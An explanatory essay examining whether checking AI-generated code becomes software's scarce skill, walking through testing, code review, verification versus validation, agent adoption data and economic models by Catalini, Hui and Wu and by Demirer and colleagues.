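# Why verifying AI-generated code and specifications may become the scarce skill in software work

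## How software is written, specified and checked

Software developers turn what people want from a computer into code, the instructions that the computer carries out. Until a few years ago, programmers wrote nearly all of this code themselves. AI systems now write a large and growing part of it, along with many of the documents that describe what the code should do. Someone or something still has to check that the results are right, and many people in the industry argue that this will become the scarce skill in software work. To judge that argument, a reader needs to know what checking involves, and a small change to an online shop illustrates most of it.

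### From a request to a release

Suppose the shop handles refunds by e-mail. A customer writes in, and a clerk looks up the order and sends the money back. The support manager asks the software team to put a refund button on the order page.

That request leaves nearly everything open. Which orders qualify? Does the customer get the delivery charge back? What about someone who paid half the bill with a gift card? The team settles such questions in a specification, a statement of what the software must do. Most specifications are ordinary prose, for example: "A customer can refund an order within 30 days of placing it. The shop returns the full amount to the original card." A specification can also take the form of tests, or of formal logic. In logic, one clause for the refund button might read

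r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ p, for every order,

where p is the amount the customer paid and each r is a refund on that order. The formula covers much less than the prose does, but it is very hard to misread.

A programmer then writes the code. Even one button needs code in several files, because one piece draws the button, another checks whether the order qualifies, and another sends a refund request to the payment company. The programmer also writes automated tests, which are small programs that run the new code on chosen examples and compare the result with the expected one. One test might create a 29-day-old order for £40, press the button and confirm that £40 is refunded. Another might create a 31-day-old order and confirm that no button appears.

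The programmer has been working on a copy of the code, so the edits don't affect the real shop yet. The next step is to bundle them into a pull request, a proposed set of changes that is checked before it joins the main code. Engineers at Meta, the company behind Facebook, call this a diff. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine there. The programmer explains the change and how it will be tested, then asks one or more colleagues for a code review, an inspection by someone who didn't write the change. Reviewers attach comments to particular lines, and the programmer revises and resubmits until they accept the change or the programmer abandons it. An accepted change can then be merged, meaning added to the main code.

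The company later releases the new version to customers, often in stages, starting with a small share of users and adding more as it monitors the results. Engineers keep checking logs and other measurements after the release so they can quickly return to the previous version (a rollback) if something breaks.

### What each check can show

A passing test shows only that the code gave the expected result on one example. If the shop sells goods for up to £10,000, there are a million possible prices in pence and a million possible refund amounts, which makes a trillion pairs. A computer running a million tests a second would need about eleven and a half days to check them all, and those tests would cover only a customer who presses the button once, on a good connection. They would miss customers who double-click, and payment companies that send the money but fail to confirm it, which makes the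 shop's code try again. Programmers therefore test the examples that seem most likely to cause trouble, and defects survive in the cases nobody thought of. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that code satisfies a formal specification, covers all trillion pairs at once, but only for the properties that someone has written down. Tests can also miss a misunderstanding when the same author writes both the code and the tests. A programmer who takes "30 days" to mean 30 working days will write both that way, and the test will pass.

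Static analysis tools examine code without running it, so they can check branches that no test has ever exercised. They are good at finding mistakes that follow a recognisable pattern, such as a calculation that uses a value before it has been set, or a database query that includes raw text from a customer, which an attacker could exploit. They cannot be perfect, because a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, a non-trivial question about what the program will do. Toolmakers therefore have to accept some missed defects or some false alarms, and most accept a little of both.

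Companies also run cruder automatic checks. Meta's look at file paths, numerical thresholds and descriptive data about a change, but Adams and colleagues point out that these don't show what the change does. The checks can therefore rate a huge but trivial clean-up as dangerous and a small logic error as harmless. Partly to address this problem, Meta added an AI reviewer, an AI system that inspects a proposed change.

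Human reviewers can notice what is missing. Someone who reads the refund code may remember that the shop sells gift cards and ask where the money goes when a customer has paid with one, even if neither the code nor the tests mention gift cards. A reviewer can also object that the whole design is clumsy and suggest another. But the quality of a review depends on how much there is to read and whether the reviewer knows what the change is for. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, recalls a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers, whose main difficulties with review were getting timely feedback, the size of the changes and understanding the reasons for them. Only 26% of those developers said they always wrote a detailed description of the code under review. Reviewers also had a habit of arguing over trifles while serious problems went unexamined, which programmers call bikeshedding.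 An approval therefore shows that somebody accepted a change, but it is weaker evidence that the person understood it.

Staged release exposes new code to conditions that no test bench has, such as real customers with old phones and unusual banks. However, it can miss rare defects. If the shop handles 50,000 refunds a day and gives the new button to 1% of its customers, about 500 refunds a day pass through the new code. A defect that affects one refund in 10,000 then has only about a 30% chance of appearing in the first week, but after full release it will occur about five times a day.

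Engineers call a fault an escaped defect when it has passed every check and reached the released software. By then only monitoring is left, and it covers only what engineers have chosen to measure. A jump in failed payments will set off an alarm, but a refund that goes smoothly to someone who wasn't entitled to it probably won't. Monitoring also detects problems only after they happen, and a rollback restores the old code but doesn't recover money already paid out.

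### Verification and validation

The everyday word "checking" covers two tasks that engineers name separately. Verification means establishing that software meets its specification, and validation means establishing that the specification matches what people need.

The team builds exactly what the specification above requires, including the limit of 30 days from the date of the order, and every test passes. But the shop also sells sofas, which take six weeks to arrive, so the refund button disappears from the order page before the customer receives the sofa. The software passes verification but fails validation. Comparing the code with the specification more carefully won't reveal the fault, because the two agree.

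Now suppose the team had talked to the support staff first and written the better rule, 30 days from delivery, but the programmer made a mistake. A customer who presses the button twice on a £40 order receives £80. The specification describes what people need, but the code does not meet it, so the button passes validation but fails verification. The refund formula is enough to expose the error, since 40 + 40 is more than 40.

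Automated tests and static analysis help almost entirely with verification. A human reviewer can help with validation, but only if they know about the sofas. Staged release can also help if someone reads the complaints. The direct way to validate a refund button is to show a working version to the support manager and a few customers and ask whether it is what they wanted.

Writing code overlaps with writing specifications. If the team never decided whether "the full amount" in the shop's specification includes the delivery charge, the programmer has to pick an answer to finish the code, and that answer becomes the shop's policy without anyone having agreed to it. Programmers have always filled such gaps, usually with some knowledge of the business or a colleague to ask, but when an AI system writes the code, the system fills them instead.

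### What review does besides finding defects

Code review does more than catch defects, which makes it harder to judge or replace on the number of defects caught alone. Adams and colleagues note that engineers take more care when they expect colleagues to examine their code, and they describe review as a primary means of coordination at Meta, where engineers share one very large body of code and move between projects. Houck, a researcher at DX, a company that measures developers' productivity, adds that review spreads knowledge of how a system fits together, gives a team joint ownership of its code and teaches junior engineers how experienced ones think. After a review of the refund button, for example, two people know how refunds work, so the team still has that knowledge if one of them leaves.

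Review also assigns responsibility. An approval records that a second person agreed to the change, so if the shop starts paying refunds twice, that person can be asked why. Developers in research that Houck summarises were happy for AI to flag risky changes and take over routine checks, but they did not want it to merge code on its own or take final accountability. Similarly, Meta lets an automated system approve certain low-risk changes by its engineers, but excludes code that falls under SOX, the American Sarbanes–Oxley Act on the accuracy of company accounts. The Act might well cover refund code at a listed company.

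These benefits are harder to count than defects, so they are easy to leave out of a calculation. According to Houck, Meta's engineers acknowledge that knowledge transfer could suffer as automated review expands, and they advise companies to monitor it.

### From autocomplete to agents

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) divide AI coding tools into three generations in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. With autocomplete, the programmer starts typing the refund code and the tool proposes the next few lines, which the programmer accepts or rejects. The next two generations are coding agents, AI systems that plan, write, run and revise code with little human direction. With an interactive coding agent, the programmer asks for a refund button in plain language and steers while the agent edits the files and runs the tests. An autonomous coding agent produces a finished pull request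 from only a description of the task.

Meta's RACER is an autonomous tool that fits into the older routine. Developers give it well-defined chores, such as removing unused code. It makes the change in an isolated environment, runs its checks and submits a diff, then revises the diff when reviewers comment or a test fails. Adams and colleagues report that Meta was merging about 3,000 RACER diffs a week into its main code, 59% of them without any human revision.

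The best recent industry-wide count of such work comes from telemetry, data that systems record automatically as people use them. It appears in GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the annual report of the platform that hosts much of the world's code. More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began as an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents drafted 110 million pull requests that month, roughly six times as many as in March. The figure counts pull requests, not lines of code, and as Rojas (2026) explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, it includes only agents that GitHub can detect, so GitHub treats it as a minimum. Agents often leave a trace, such as a line that names them as co-author, but autocomplete does not. On these rounded numbers,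 pull requests with no detected agent also grew, from around 90 million in March to about 160 million in September, and people are unlikely to have typed all of those unaided.

Broad figures for AI's share of code, as opposed to its share of pull requests, come mostly from surveys. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers conducted between May and July 2026. On average, they estimated that agents had written about 47% of their code for work in the previous month, and that they had written 38% themselves with some AI help and 27% entirely by hand. The shares add up to 112% because respondents chose from bands such as 21–40% and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. Estimates varied widely, and about 22% of developers said they left more than four-fifths of their code to agents.

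DX arrived at a similar number by asking developers at over 400 companies. *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (DX, 2026) gives a preliminary figure of 51.9% for April to June. DX warns that developers' answers can be too low where agents work unattended, and too high where developers believe their employer is judging them on their use of AI. It treats the number as the share of work that developers hand to AI, not as a literal measure of code. That caution seems wise, because DX's own figures for the first quarter of 2026 differ. The same article gives 27.4%, while *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (DX, 2026), which draws on a somewhat larger set of companies, gives 34%.

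Individual companies can be well above the averages. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers still had to approve the AI-generated code.

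## The argument and the premises it needs

When people wrote all the code, review kept pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Osmani, a software engineer, calls this "a happy accident of relative speed" in *Agentic Code Review* (2026). An agent now produces a thousand lines in less time than a person needs for a paragraph, but people read no faster than before. Osmani concludes that review is "the most leveraged skill in software right now".

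Suppose the refund button took eight hours to write and one hour to check. In 36 hours, a team could finish four such buttons, with four of those hours going to checking. If an agent cuts the writing to ten minutes of a person's time and the check still takes an hour, the team can finish about 31 buttons in the same 36 hours, with about 31 of those hours going to checking. Even if writing took no time at all, the total would rise only to 36. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on automated discovery, contains a general version of this result: when checking a candidate takes far more resources than generating it, the rate of discovery depends mainly on the speed of checking.

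That makes checking a bottleneck. To get from there to a scarce skill, the argument needs four premises.

1. AI lowers the cost of producing code and documents faster than it lowers the cost of checking them.
2. Unchecked output is worth little, or is risky to use.
3. People must do a good part of the checking.
4. Few people can do it well, and nobody can train many more of them quickly.

Any of these could turn out to be false, and it is worth deciding in advance what would count against them.

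The premise about costs would fail if the hours a team spent checking each change fell as fast as the hours it spent writing one, with no rise in escaped defects. Defects have to be counted because a team can always save time by checking less. *VEX-Bench* (2026) reports the costs of generating and checking documents, in this case false articles written by AI models and fact-checked by an AI agent. With the cheapest models, an article cost about 0.1 cents to generate and more than 20 cents to check, so a large gap can remain even when machines do both jobs. But a ratio at one date can't show which cost is falling faster, and a design document for a refund system differs from a fake news story. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect a gap, though it concerns scientific papers. An author structures an argument once,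 but every reader who wants to rely on it has to reconstruct it.

The premise about unchecked output would be weaker if companies that merged agents' code unread had no more incidents than companies that checked similar code, and their software was no less useful. The premise is already false for some software. Osmani says the right amount of review depends on what happens when the code breaks, how long it will be used and how many people need to understand it. A prototype that its only user will throw away next week hardly needs a reviewer. A company may also skip the check because its customers would bear most of the loss.

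Whether people must do the checking depends partly on ability. If AI reviewers found as large a share of the defects in unfamiliar changes as skilled people do, most of the case for human checkers would disappear. The programmer Armin Ronacher thinks some of it would remain. In *The Final Bottleneck* (2026), he accepts that a very capable machine may already have criticised the code before any person sees it, but argues that machines can't be accountable, so someone who can be has to understand what they produced. To overcome that argument, customers, regulators and insurers would have to accept a machine's approval, which they might do if a company took responsibility for the product. Ronacher mentions the textile mills, where the individual weaver stopped being responsible for bad cloth and the factory simply replaced it. Accountability may therefore depend more on a firm that pays for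 its mistakes than on a person with a rare skill.

People who check AI-generated work needn't read all of it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about coding agents, considers being able to verify their work confidently part of the key skill in using them, but adds that reviewing every line has never been the most effective way to validate a change.

The premise about supply is the easiest to test in principle. It would be false if employers filled reviewing jobs at the usual wage in the usual time, or if newcomers with a few months of training could find as large a share of defects as experienced reviewers do.

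### The sudoku objection

Many people's first reaction to the premise about costs is that checking is easier than producing. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku. Solving a puzzle means trying many candidates, but checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of proving that a large number is prime. This can take a lot of computation, but the computer can also produce a certificate that lets anyone confirm the result quickly. Some optimisation problems work the same way, so a phone might verify an answer that only a powerful computer could find.

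An easy check can still become the slow step if producing the work speeds up more than checking it does, and the premise is about that difference. Suppose a person needs twenty minutes to solve a sudoku and one minute to check it. If a program then solves it in a millisecond, checking by hand takes 60,000 times as long as solving, even though the check is no harder than before. With sudoku, the program can do the checking too, because the rules are complete and a machine can apply them.

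Most code doesn't come with rules like that. It is easy to confirm a single failure of the refund button, such as the double payment, once someone has pointed it out, but much harder to confirm that the button works for every order and customer. Cook notes the same difficulty with problems that have no solution, where it is hard to know whether you have looked hard enough.

Some code is easy to check. When an agent rewrites a slow function to make it faster, a computer can compare its output with the old version's on millions of inputs. Wei points to programming puzzles that come with thorough tests, which make any solution quick to check, but someone had to do the hard work of writing those tests first. Ordinary work seldom comes with such tests, and an agent's own tests can be based on the same misreadings as its code. Wei concedes that following someone else's data-processing code can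 take as long as writing it. He also says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working, which seems too generous. A layperson can see that the photos load, but probably won't notice that strangers can open private messages.

Wei also argues that AI systems are easiest to train on tasks whose answers are quick to check, because a machine can then mark a huge number of attempts. If that is right, agents will master the easy-to-check parts of software first, and humans will increasingly be left checking work that has no quick test.

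### Bottleneck, scarcity and pay

People who make this argument often conflate three conclusions, each of which can be true without the next. The first is that checking is a bottleneck, meaning that its capacity limits the output of the whole process. The second is that the skill of checking is scarce, meaning that demand exceeds supply at the current wage and supply grows slowly. The third and strongest is that the skill earns a premium, so people who have it are paid more than they could earn for comparable work.

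Checking can be the bottleneck in software work without being a scarce skill, if more people who can do it are available at the ordinary wage. For example, a shop's programmers and agents might open 60 pull requests a week while its reviewers get through 40, so the backlog grows by 20 a week. If the shop then hires two competent programmers at the ordinary wage, and each reviews 15 pull requests a week, capacity rises to 70 and the backlog starts to shrink.

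Rarity isn't enough either, because a skill is scarce in the economic sense only if there is demand for it. A handful of retired engineers may be the only people alive who can reliably check programs for a make of computer that nobody runs any more. Training a replacement would take years, but no one wants one, so the rarity of their skill doesn't delay any work.

A skill can be scarce and still earn nothing. For example, a volunteer may maintain a small piece of open-source software, which anyone may use for free and thousands of companies build into their products. Only the maintainer knows the code well enough to judge a proposed change, so checking becomes a bottleneck, with changes waiting until the maintainer has a free evening or weekend. The maintainer goes unpaid because each company gets the software whether or not it pays, and would be happy for another to pay.

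The premises about cost and unchecked output are enough to make checking a bottleneck, whether people or machines do it. If people must also do much of the checking, and few can, the skill is scarce. For the skill to earn a premium, two conditions outside the four premises must also hold. Employers must lose money when a defect escapes, or they have little reason to pay to prevent it. They must also be able to tell a good checker from a poor one, which is hard when a careful approval and a careless one look identical on the screen.

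*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) models a market in which some producers have spent years learning their trade and others sell output that costs almost nothing to generate. Once inspection costs more than it is worth, buyers stop inspecting and, unable to tell the two apart, pay the same for both. The skilled producers then leave, and average quality falls. The model is about producers, but the same could happen to reviewers, whose skill could then become both more needed and worse paid.

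### The economics of Catalini, Hui and Wu

The most elaborate version of the argument is a working paper by three business-school researchers. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply it to the whole economy, with "AGI" standing for artificial general intelligence. They rank tasks from i = 0, the easiest to automate, to i = 1, the hardest, and give each task two costs:

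cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

K combines computing power with the knowledge available to agents, so every task becomes cheaper to automate as K grows. The cost to verify depends on the checker's wage, w, the time before the result proves right or wrong, t, and the checker's experience, S. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can foresee a problem that a novice would discover only by waiting for it to appear.

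Companies automate a task when doing so costs less than the wage, and can afford to check the result when checking costs less than some budget. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. If those shares are 80% and 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points. Catalini and colleagues point out that the subtraction is only a rough gauge, because agents can't yet do some of the checkable tasks. If only 40% of all tasks are both cheap to automate and affordable to check, then another 40% are cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

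Two further claims concern the people who check. The "Missing Junior Loop" is about where experience comes from. In the core model, a person's stock of it grows with time spent doing routine work or practising in simulations, and decays at a steady rate as knowledge goes out of date. In the long run it settles at

S = (routine work + practice) / rate of decay.

If agents take over half of this work and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves. If wages stay the same, each check then costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues cite falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations as an early sign.

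The "Codifier's Curse" is about people who are already experts. When a reviewer writes that refunds on gift cards must go to store credit, the comment fixes one pull request and also leaves a record that can help train the next agent. An expert who refuses to leave such records gains little, since a competitor will supply them and earn the wage instead. If this happens on a large scale, reviewers would be paid a premium for checking only for a while, and their own corrections would help end it sooner.

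The authors derive four propositions. First, as K grows, agents can cheaply do nearly every task, but the share of tasks that people can affordably check remains limited by human experience. Second, when people do less routine work and get no extra practice to replace it, their experience falls and that share shrinks. Third, agents' alignment, meaning how closely their work follows human intent, settles at a lower level when the gap widens or people spend less time on oversight. Fourth, a larger checking budget, more practice and better monitoring tools all help. The Codifier's Curse appears only as a remark, and the authors leave it out of the core model to keep the mathematics manageable.

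The proofs are short because most of the argument is in the assumptions, which include all four premises. The paper assumes that K lowers the cost to automate but not the cost to verify, and that unchecked work adds nothing to useful output, even if the agents did it perfectly. It also considers AI that checks AI, at a cost that falls as K grows, but assumes that such a checker shares the agent's blind spots to a damaging degree. Any check that becomes measurable, such as passing a unit test, counts as execution, so what remains under "verification" is human work more or less by definition. On the supply side, the paper assumes that time spent checking adds nothing to a person's experience, which is hard to reconcile with Houck's observation that review is one of the ways junior engineers learn. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about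 the paper, suggests that AI practice could compress years of experience into months, which would weaken the fourth premise considerably.

The paper shows what follows from its premises, but it isn't evidence for them. In its propositions, the bottleneck is a limit on the share of tasks that people can afford to check, and that share doesn't depend on how much work arrives. If the number of agents doubles while the share stays the same, the equations give twice as much checked work. The growing review queue that a programmer might expect appears in the paper's prose instead, along with the claims that oversight can't keep up with agents and that companies will have to check samples.

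The claims about pay have weaker support. Catalini and colleagues take wages as given in their core model. In a later section, which they call a sketch, they assume that an expert's wage rises faster than the expert's experience. If the wage grows as experience to the power 1.5, a checker with twice the experience needs half the time but has a wage about 2.8 times as high, so each check costs about 41% more. On that assumption, the best checkers earn a premium, but many companies can't afford them. Experts then find work mainly where failure is expensive for the company itself, as in health care, finance or defence.

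Software is an odd fit for the theory. In an interview for Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini calls it "special" because it has the fastest feedback and the densest automated tests, and says the dynamic therefore appears there first. But in the paper's formula, fast feedback makes checking easier. Both claims can hold because feedback speed varies by defect. A compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, reports a misspelt command in milliseconds, while a security hole may go unnoticed for three years. Agents' speed is a problem mostly for defects that take a long time to surface.

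Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, a newsletter on AI research, liked the paper's ideas but wondered whether it was "theory slop". Clark thought parts of it read like AI-generated text, and that the economic theory seemed to be there more for show than for support. The authors openly thank ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for "scalable execution" and say they themselves provided "intent and verification". Clark's criticism is too harsh on the propositions, which do follow from the equations, but it is fair to the paper's confident forecasts about who will prosper, which go beyond the equations.

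### Slowing the inflow

A team with more code than it can check can limit incoming work instead of finding more checkers. Ronacher gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source project that had more than 2,500 pull requests open in February 2026. If work arrives faster than people can deal with it, a longer queue only postpones the problem, and many of the waiting changes go out of date before anyone can merge them. Engineers deal with overloaded computer systems by making the senders slow down or by turning some of the work away. Pi, an agent framework, turns work away by automatically closing pull requests from people the project doesn't yet trust.

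The database project SQLite is stricter and does not accept agentic code, according to its notice to coding agents, which Willison quotes. Its developers will still look at a concise, well-written pull request as a demonstration, then reimplement the change themselves.

Another option is to move the checks earlier. In *Agentic Code Quality*, Osmani recommends automatic constraints throughout an agent's work, so that compilers, tests and security rules reject bad code long before a person sees it. On this view, a single human check at the end is bound to create a queue.

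A team with an overloaded reviewer can therefore hire, automate, turn work away or merge code without reviewing it, and only hiring directly raises demand for people who can check the work. A volunteer project loses little by turning work away. A company that does so gives up some of the speed it bought the agents for, and its rivals may not do the same. Murray's article on Catalini's work, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, describes how competitive pressure can push companies to deploy systems before people have fully checked them. Ronacher doesn't claim to know how to make the faster pace work, and expects society to insist that someone take responsibility for what ships. "I too am the bottleneck now," Ronacher writes, adding that this was just as true two years earlier.

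## How much extra code becomes extra software

If checking limits what software teams can finish, a surge in code should lead to a much smaller rise in finished products. Demirer and colleagues worked out how that would happen and then measured it on more than 100,000 developers. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, calls the result the clearest recent evidence that the bottleneck has moved. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) goes further and concludes that evaluating code has replaced writing it as a developer's primary skill. The Demirer study is good evidence that something after the writing now limits output. It is much weaker evidence for LeadDev's conclusion, because checking is only part of the work between writing code and releasing it.

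### From lines of code to a release

Demirer and colleagues treat software production as a chain of six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. A commit is a bundle of related edits that a programmer saves with a short description, and a release is a numbered version ready for users. Each layer after the first combines the output of the layer below with new work. For the refund button, somebody has to fit the new lines into the right files, decide which edits belong together, get the pull request through review and choose when to release the result.

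AI can add to that effort by making a person's own work faster, as autocomplete does. It can also do a piece of work by itself, and then the amount that counts is

min(a, φh),

the smaller of a and φh. Here a is the amount of work the AI produces, h is the time people spend reviewing it, and φ (phi) is the amount of AI work that one hour of review can clear. Suppose an agent drafts 50 pull requests in a week, while the team has ten hours for review and can clear three pull requests an hour. Then φh is 30, so 30 of the 50 count and the other 20 add nothing. An agent that drafted 500 would leave the total at 30. The team could raise it by spending more hours on review, or by using an agent whose work is quicker to review, which increases φ. If φ grew without limit, nobody would need to review anything, but that depends on how much of the checking AI can do.

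Like Catalini and colleagues, Demirer and colleagues assume that unreviewed work is worth nothing. Their data don't test that assumption.

### How much of a gain survives

Suppose AI multiplies the output of one layer by A, while people put the same effort as before into the next layer. The next layer's output then grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The symbol θ (theta) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly a layer's output responds to the work arriving from below. At θ = 0.5, one per cent more code gives about half a per cent more output. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily the work from below and the effort at the layer can replace each other. If σ is above 1, plenty of code can largely make up for a lack of effort. If it is below 1, the two are complements, so more of one adds little without more of the other. The symbol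 ρ (rho) restates σ in a form that suits the algebra.

Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With θ at 0.5, a value they use for illustration, doubling the code gives

[0.5 × 2⁻³ + 0.5]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21,

or about 21% more output at the next layer. Ten times the code gives about 26% more. Unlimited code also gives no more than 26%, because the first term has by then shrunk to nothing and only the unchanged effort remains.

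If people also double their effort at the next layer, for instance by spending twice as long on review, ten times the code yields about 2.5 times the output. Doubling the effort without any extra code would add only 21%.

The ceiling on extra output rises steeply with σ, from 100% at σ = 0.5 to 700% at σ = 0.75. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, and ten times the code yields about 3.2 times the output even if nobody works any harder.

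A gain in lines of code has to pass through five further layers before it reaches a release, and it shrinks at each one. The value of θ that best fits the data is about 0.75, which lets more of the gain through than 0.5 would and caps the gain from a single layer at 59%. With these values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9% after all five layers. An agent that produces whole pull requests can raise releases more than a tool that only speeds up typing, because its gains have fewer layers left to pass through.

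### What the developers produced

To measure the real effects, Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's telemetry on GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. They determined when each developer first used a tool from subscription and usage records, or from traces in public code, such as a configuration file for the agent Claude Code. Microsoft owns GitHub, and two of the three researchers, Demirer and Musolff, are paid research consultants for Microsoft.

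Demirer and colleagues then ran a matched event study, which compares people before and after an event with similar people who didn't experience it. They matched each adopter with a developer who had a similar record and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately. They followed both groups from 11 weeks before adoption to 30 weeks after, and measured the lasting effect over weeks 21 to 30 because people try a new tool out heavily at first.

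The table gives those lasting effects. Its last row is a comparison with Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software to run the same way on any machine.

| Tool adopted | Lines | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +51% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Interactive agents | +741% | +187% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +52% | +34% | +72% | +14% | not measured |
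| Docker | +183% | +68% | +23% | +22% | +4% | +12% |

Together, the three generations of AI tools account for 180% more commits, about 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which don't publish releases themselves, but the figure for commits includes them. Without agents, the increase in commits is roughly 145%, still much larger than the 30% for releases.

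The 180% is also an average of individual percentages, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 100 to 200. Less active developers had far larger percentage gains. For the most active quarter, the gains from the three tools add up to about 90%, so total work on GitHub must have grown by less than 180%. However, the same downward slope appears among both busy and occasional developers.

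The release figure covers only developers who already had a release in the weeks before adoption, because Demirer and colleagues couldn't calculate a percentage change for anyone else. This left 2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code users in the commit analysis and excluded anyone who shipped a first product thanks to an agent. The rise in releases also varied by tool, from 29% among Claude Code users to almost nothing among users of GitHub's interactive agent.

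The Docker comparison is a bigger problem for the model than Demirer and colleagues acknowledge. They write that the tools without AI had much smaller effects at every layer, which is true compared with agents but not with autocomplete. Docker's adopters gained more than autocomplete's in files, pull requests and releases, although the difference in releases is well within the margin of error. Some of this may be a real benefit of Docker. But much the same slope appeared without any AI, and the estimate of σ uses only the autocomplete row. It comes from finding the θ and σ that best fit five numbers, assuming both are the same at every layer. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and the exercise suggestive, which seems right. The shortfall in releases is well established, but the σ of 0.25 is a rough fit.

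With that fit, the model also predicts much too small an effect for interactive agents. Releases rose 20% with these agents, about twice what the model allows even with unlimited code, if agents only speed up writing it. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help at the higher layers, for example by summarising changes for reviewers. That is plausible, but an error in the model could produce the same mismatch.

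### More apps, but no more use

A release on GitHub may never reach a customer, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by mid-2026. Google's Play Store had been shrinking for years, but its monthly count of new apps recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000. Only SourceForge, an old site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

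Total use of new apps did not rise with their number. For the three stores with usage data, Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps collected in their first three months. The totals stayed roughly level for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

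The researchers see two possible reasons why the extra apps get little use, and can't tell which is right. The apps may be poor, perhaps because their makers skipped the testing and polishing that AI hasn't made easy. Or the apps may be fine, but people have limited attention, and search results and word of mouth haven't expanded to match the supply. Better checking would help only in the first case.

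Demirer and colleagues go too far when they also conclude that the new apps haven't given people software better suited to their tastes. They reason that such apps would have found at least a small audience. But if the number of new Apple apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings, a modest audience, fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with that many ratings still rose by a third.

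App store data also miss software that organisations build for themselves, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 with 1,719 responses, in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. The survey result doesn't show how much spending was involved or whether the tools work well, and Malo and colleagues also found that purchased software's share of American investment had grown. They list verifying a tool separately from writing it when they describe the costs of building instead of buying, and they leave open whether better agents will make verification cheaper.

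### What else could hold releases back

Some of the extra code doesn't become software people use, and the slope in the table doesn't show what happens to it. Demirer and colleagues tend to attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps, but their data can't separate these bottlenecks from each other or from several other causes.

None of the six measures in the table covers review. Demirer and colleagues didn't record how long reviewers took, how many changes they rejected or how carefully they read. They estimated σ from autocomplete, which in their model produces nothing to review under the min(a, φh) rule, because the developer still writes every line. The 0.25 therefore describes how code combines with all later human effort, including design decisions and coordination, rather than with checking in particular.

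Even more important, the counts of lines, files and commits cover only each project's main branch, which holds its main code. For autocomplete and interactive agents, the extra commits had therefore already passed whatever review the project required, or the developer had added them directly. A backlog of code awaiting review would limit the number of these commits, but it can't directly explain why 109% more of them led to only 20% more releases.

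Checking could still have an indirect effect, because the same person often does several of these jobs. A developer who spends the afternoon reading an agent's code has less time to prepare a release. Demirer and colleagues hold effort at the higher layers fixed to keep the mathematics manageable, but say that in practice developers would shift their time. If agents reduce the time developers spend writing code, developers can use some of that time for reviewing and releasing, and the worked example shows how much that could help.

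Deciding what to build may matter more than checking it. Demirbas (2026), a computer scientist who blogged about the study, is sceptical of the tidy chain of layers and compares the results with Amdahl's law. That law from computing says that the part of a job you can't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI speeds up a share P of the work by a factor of S, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

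1 / [(1 − P) + P/S].

Demirbas finds that a P of about 35% fits all three generations of tools. Even infinitely fast agents would then raise shipped software by only about 54%. Demirbas thinks 35% looks like the share of the week developers spend writing code, with the other 65% spent finding and defining tasks, planning and communicating. P stays near 35% partly by luck, because the figures for interactive agents leave out the gain from autocomplete and the final figures include it.

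Amdahl's law is the pass-through formula with one layer and an elasticity σ of 0.5. A one-layer model like this can match the overall drop from commits to releases about as well as a chain of layers with σ at 0.25. In the same post, Demirbas calls human review a strict bottleneck, but the arithmetic is the same whether the fixed 65% is review or meetings.

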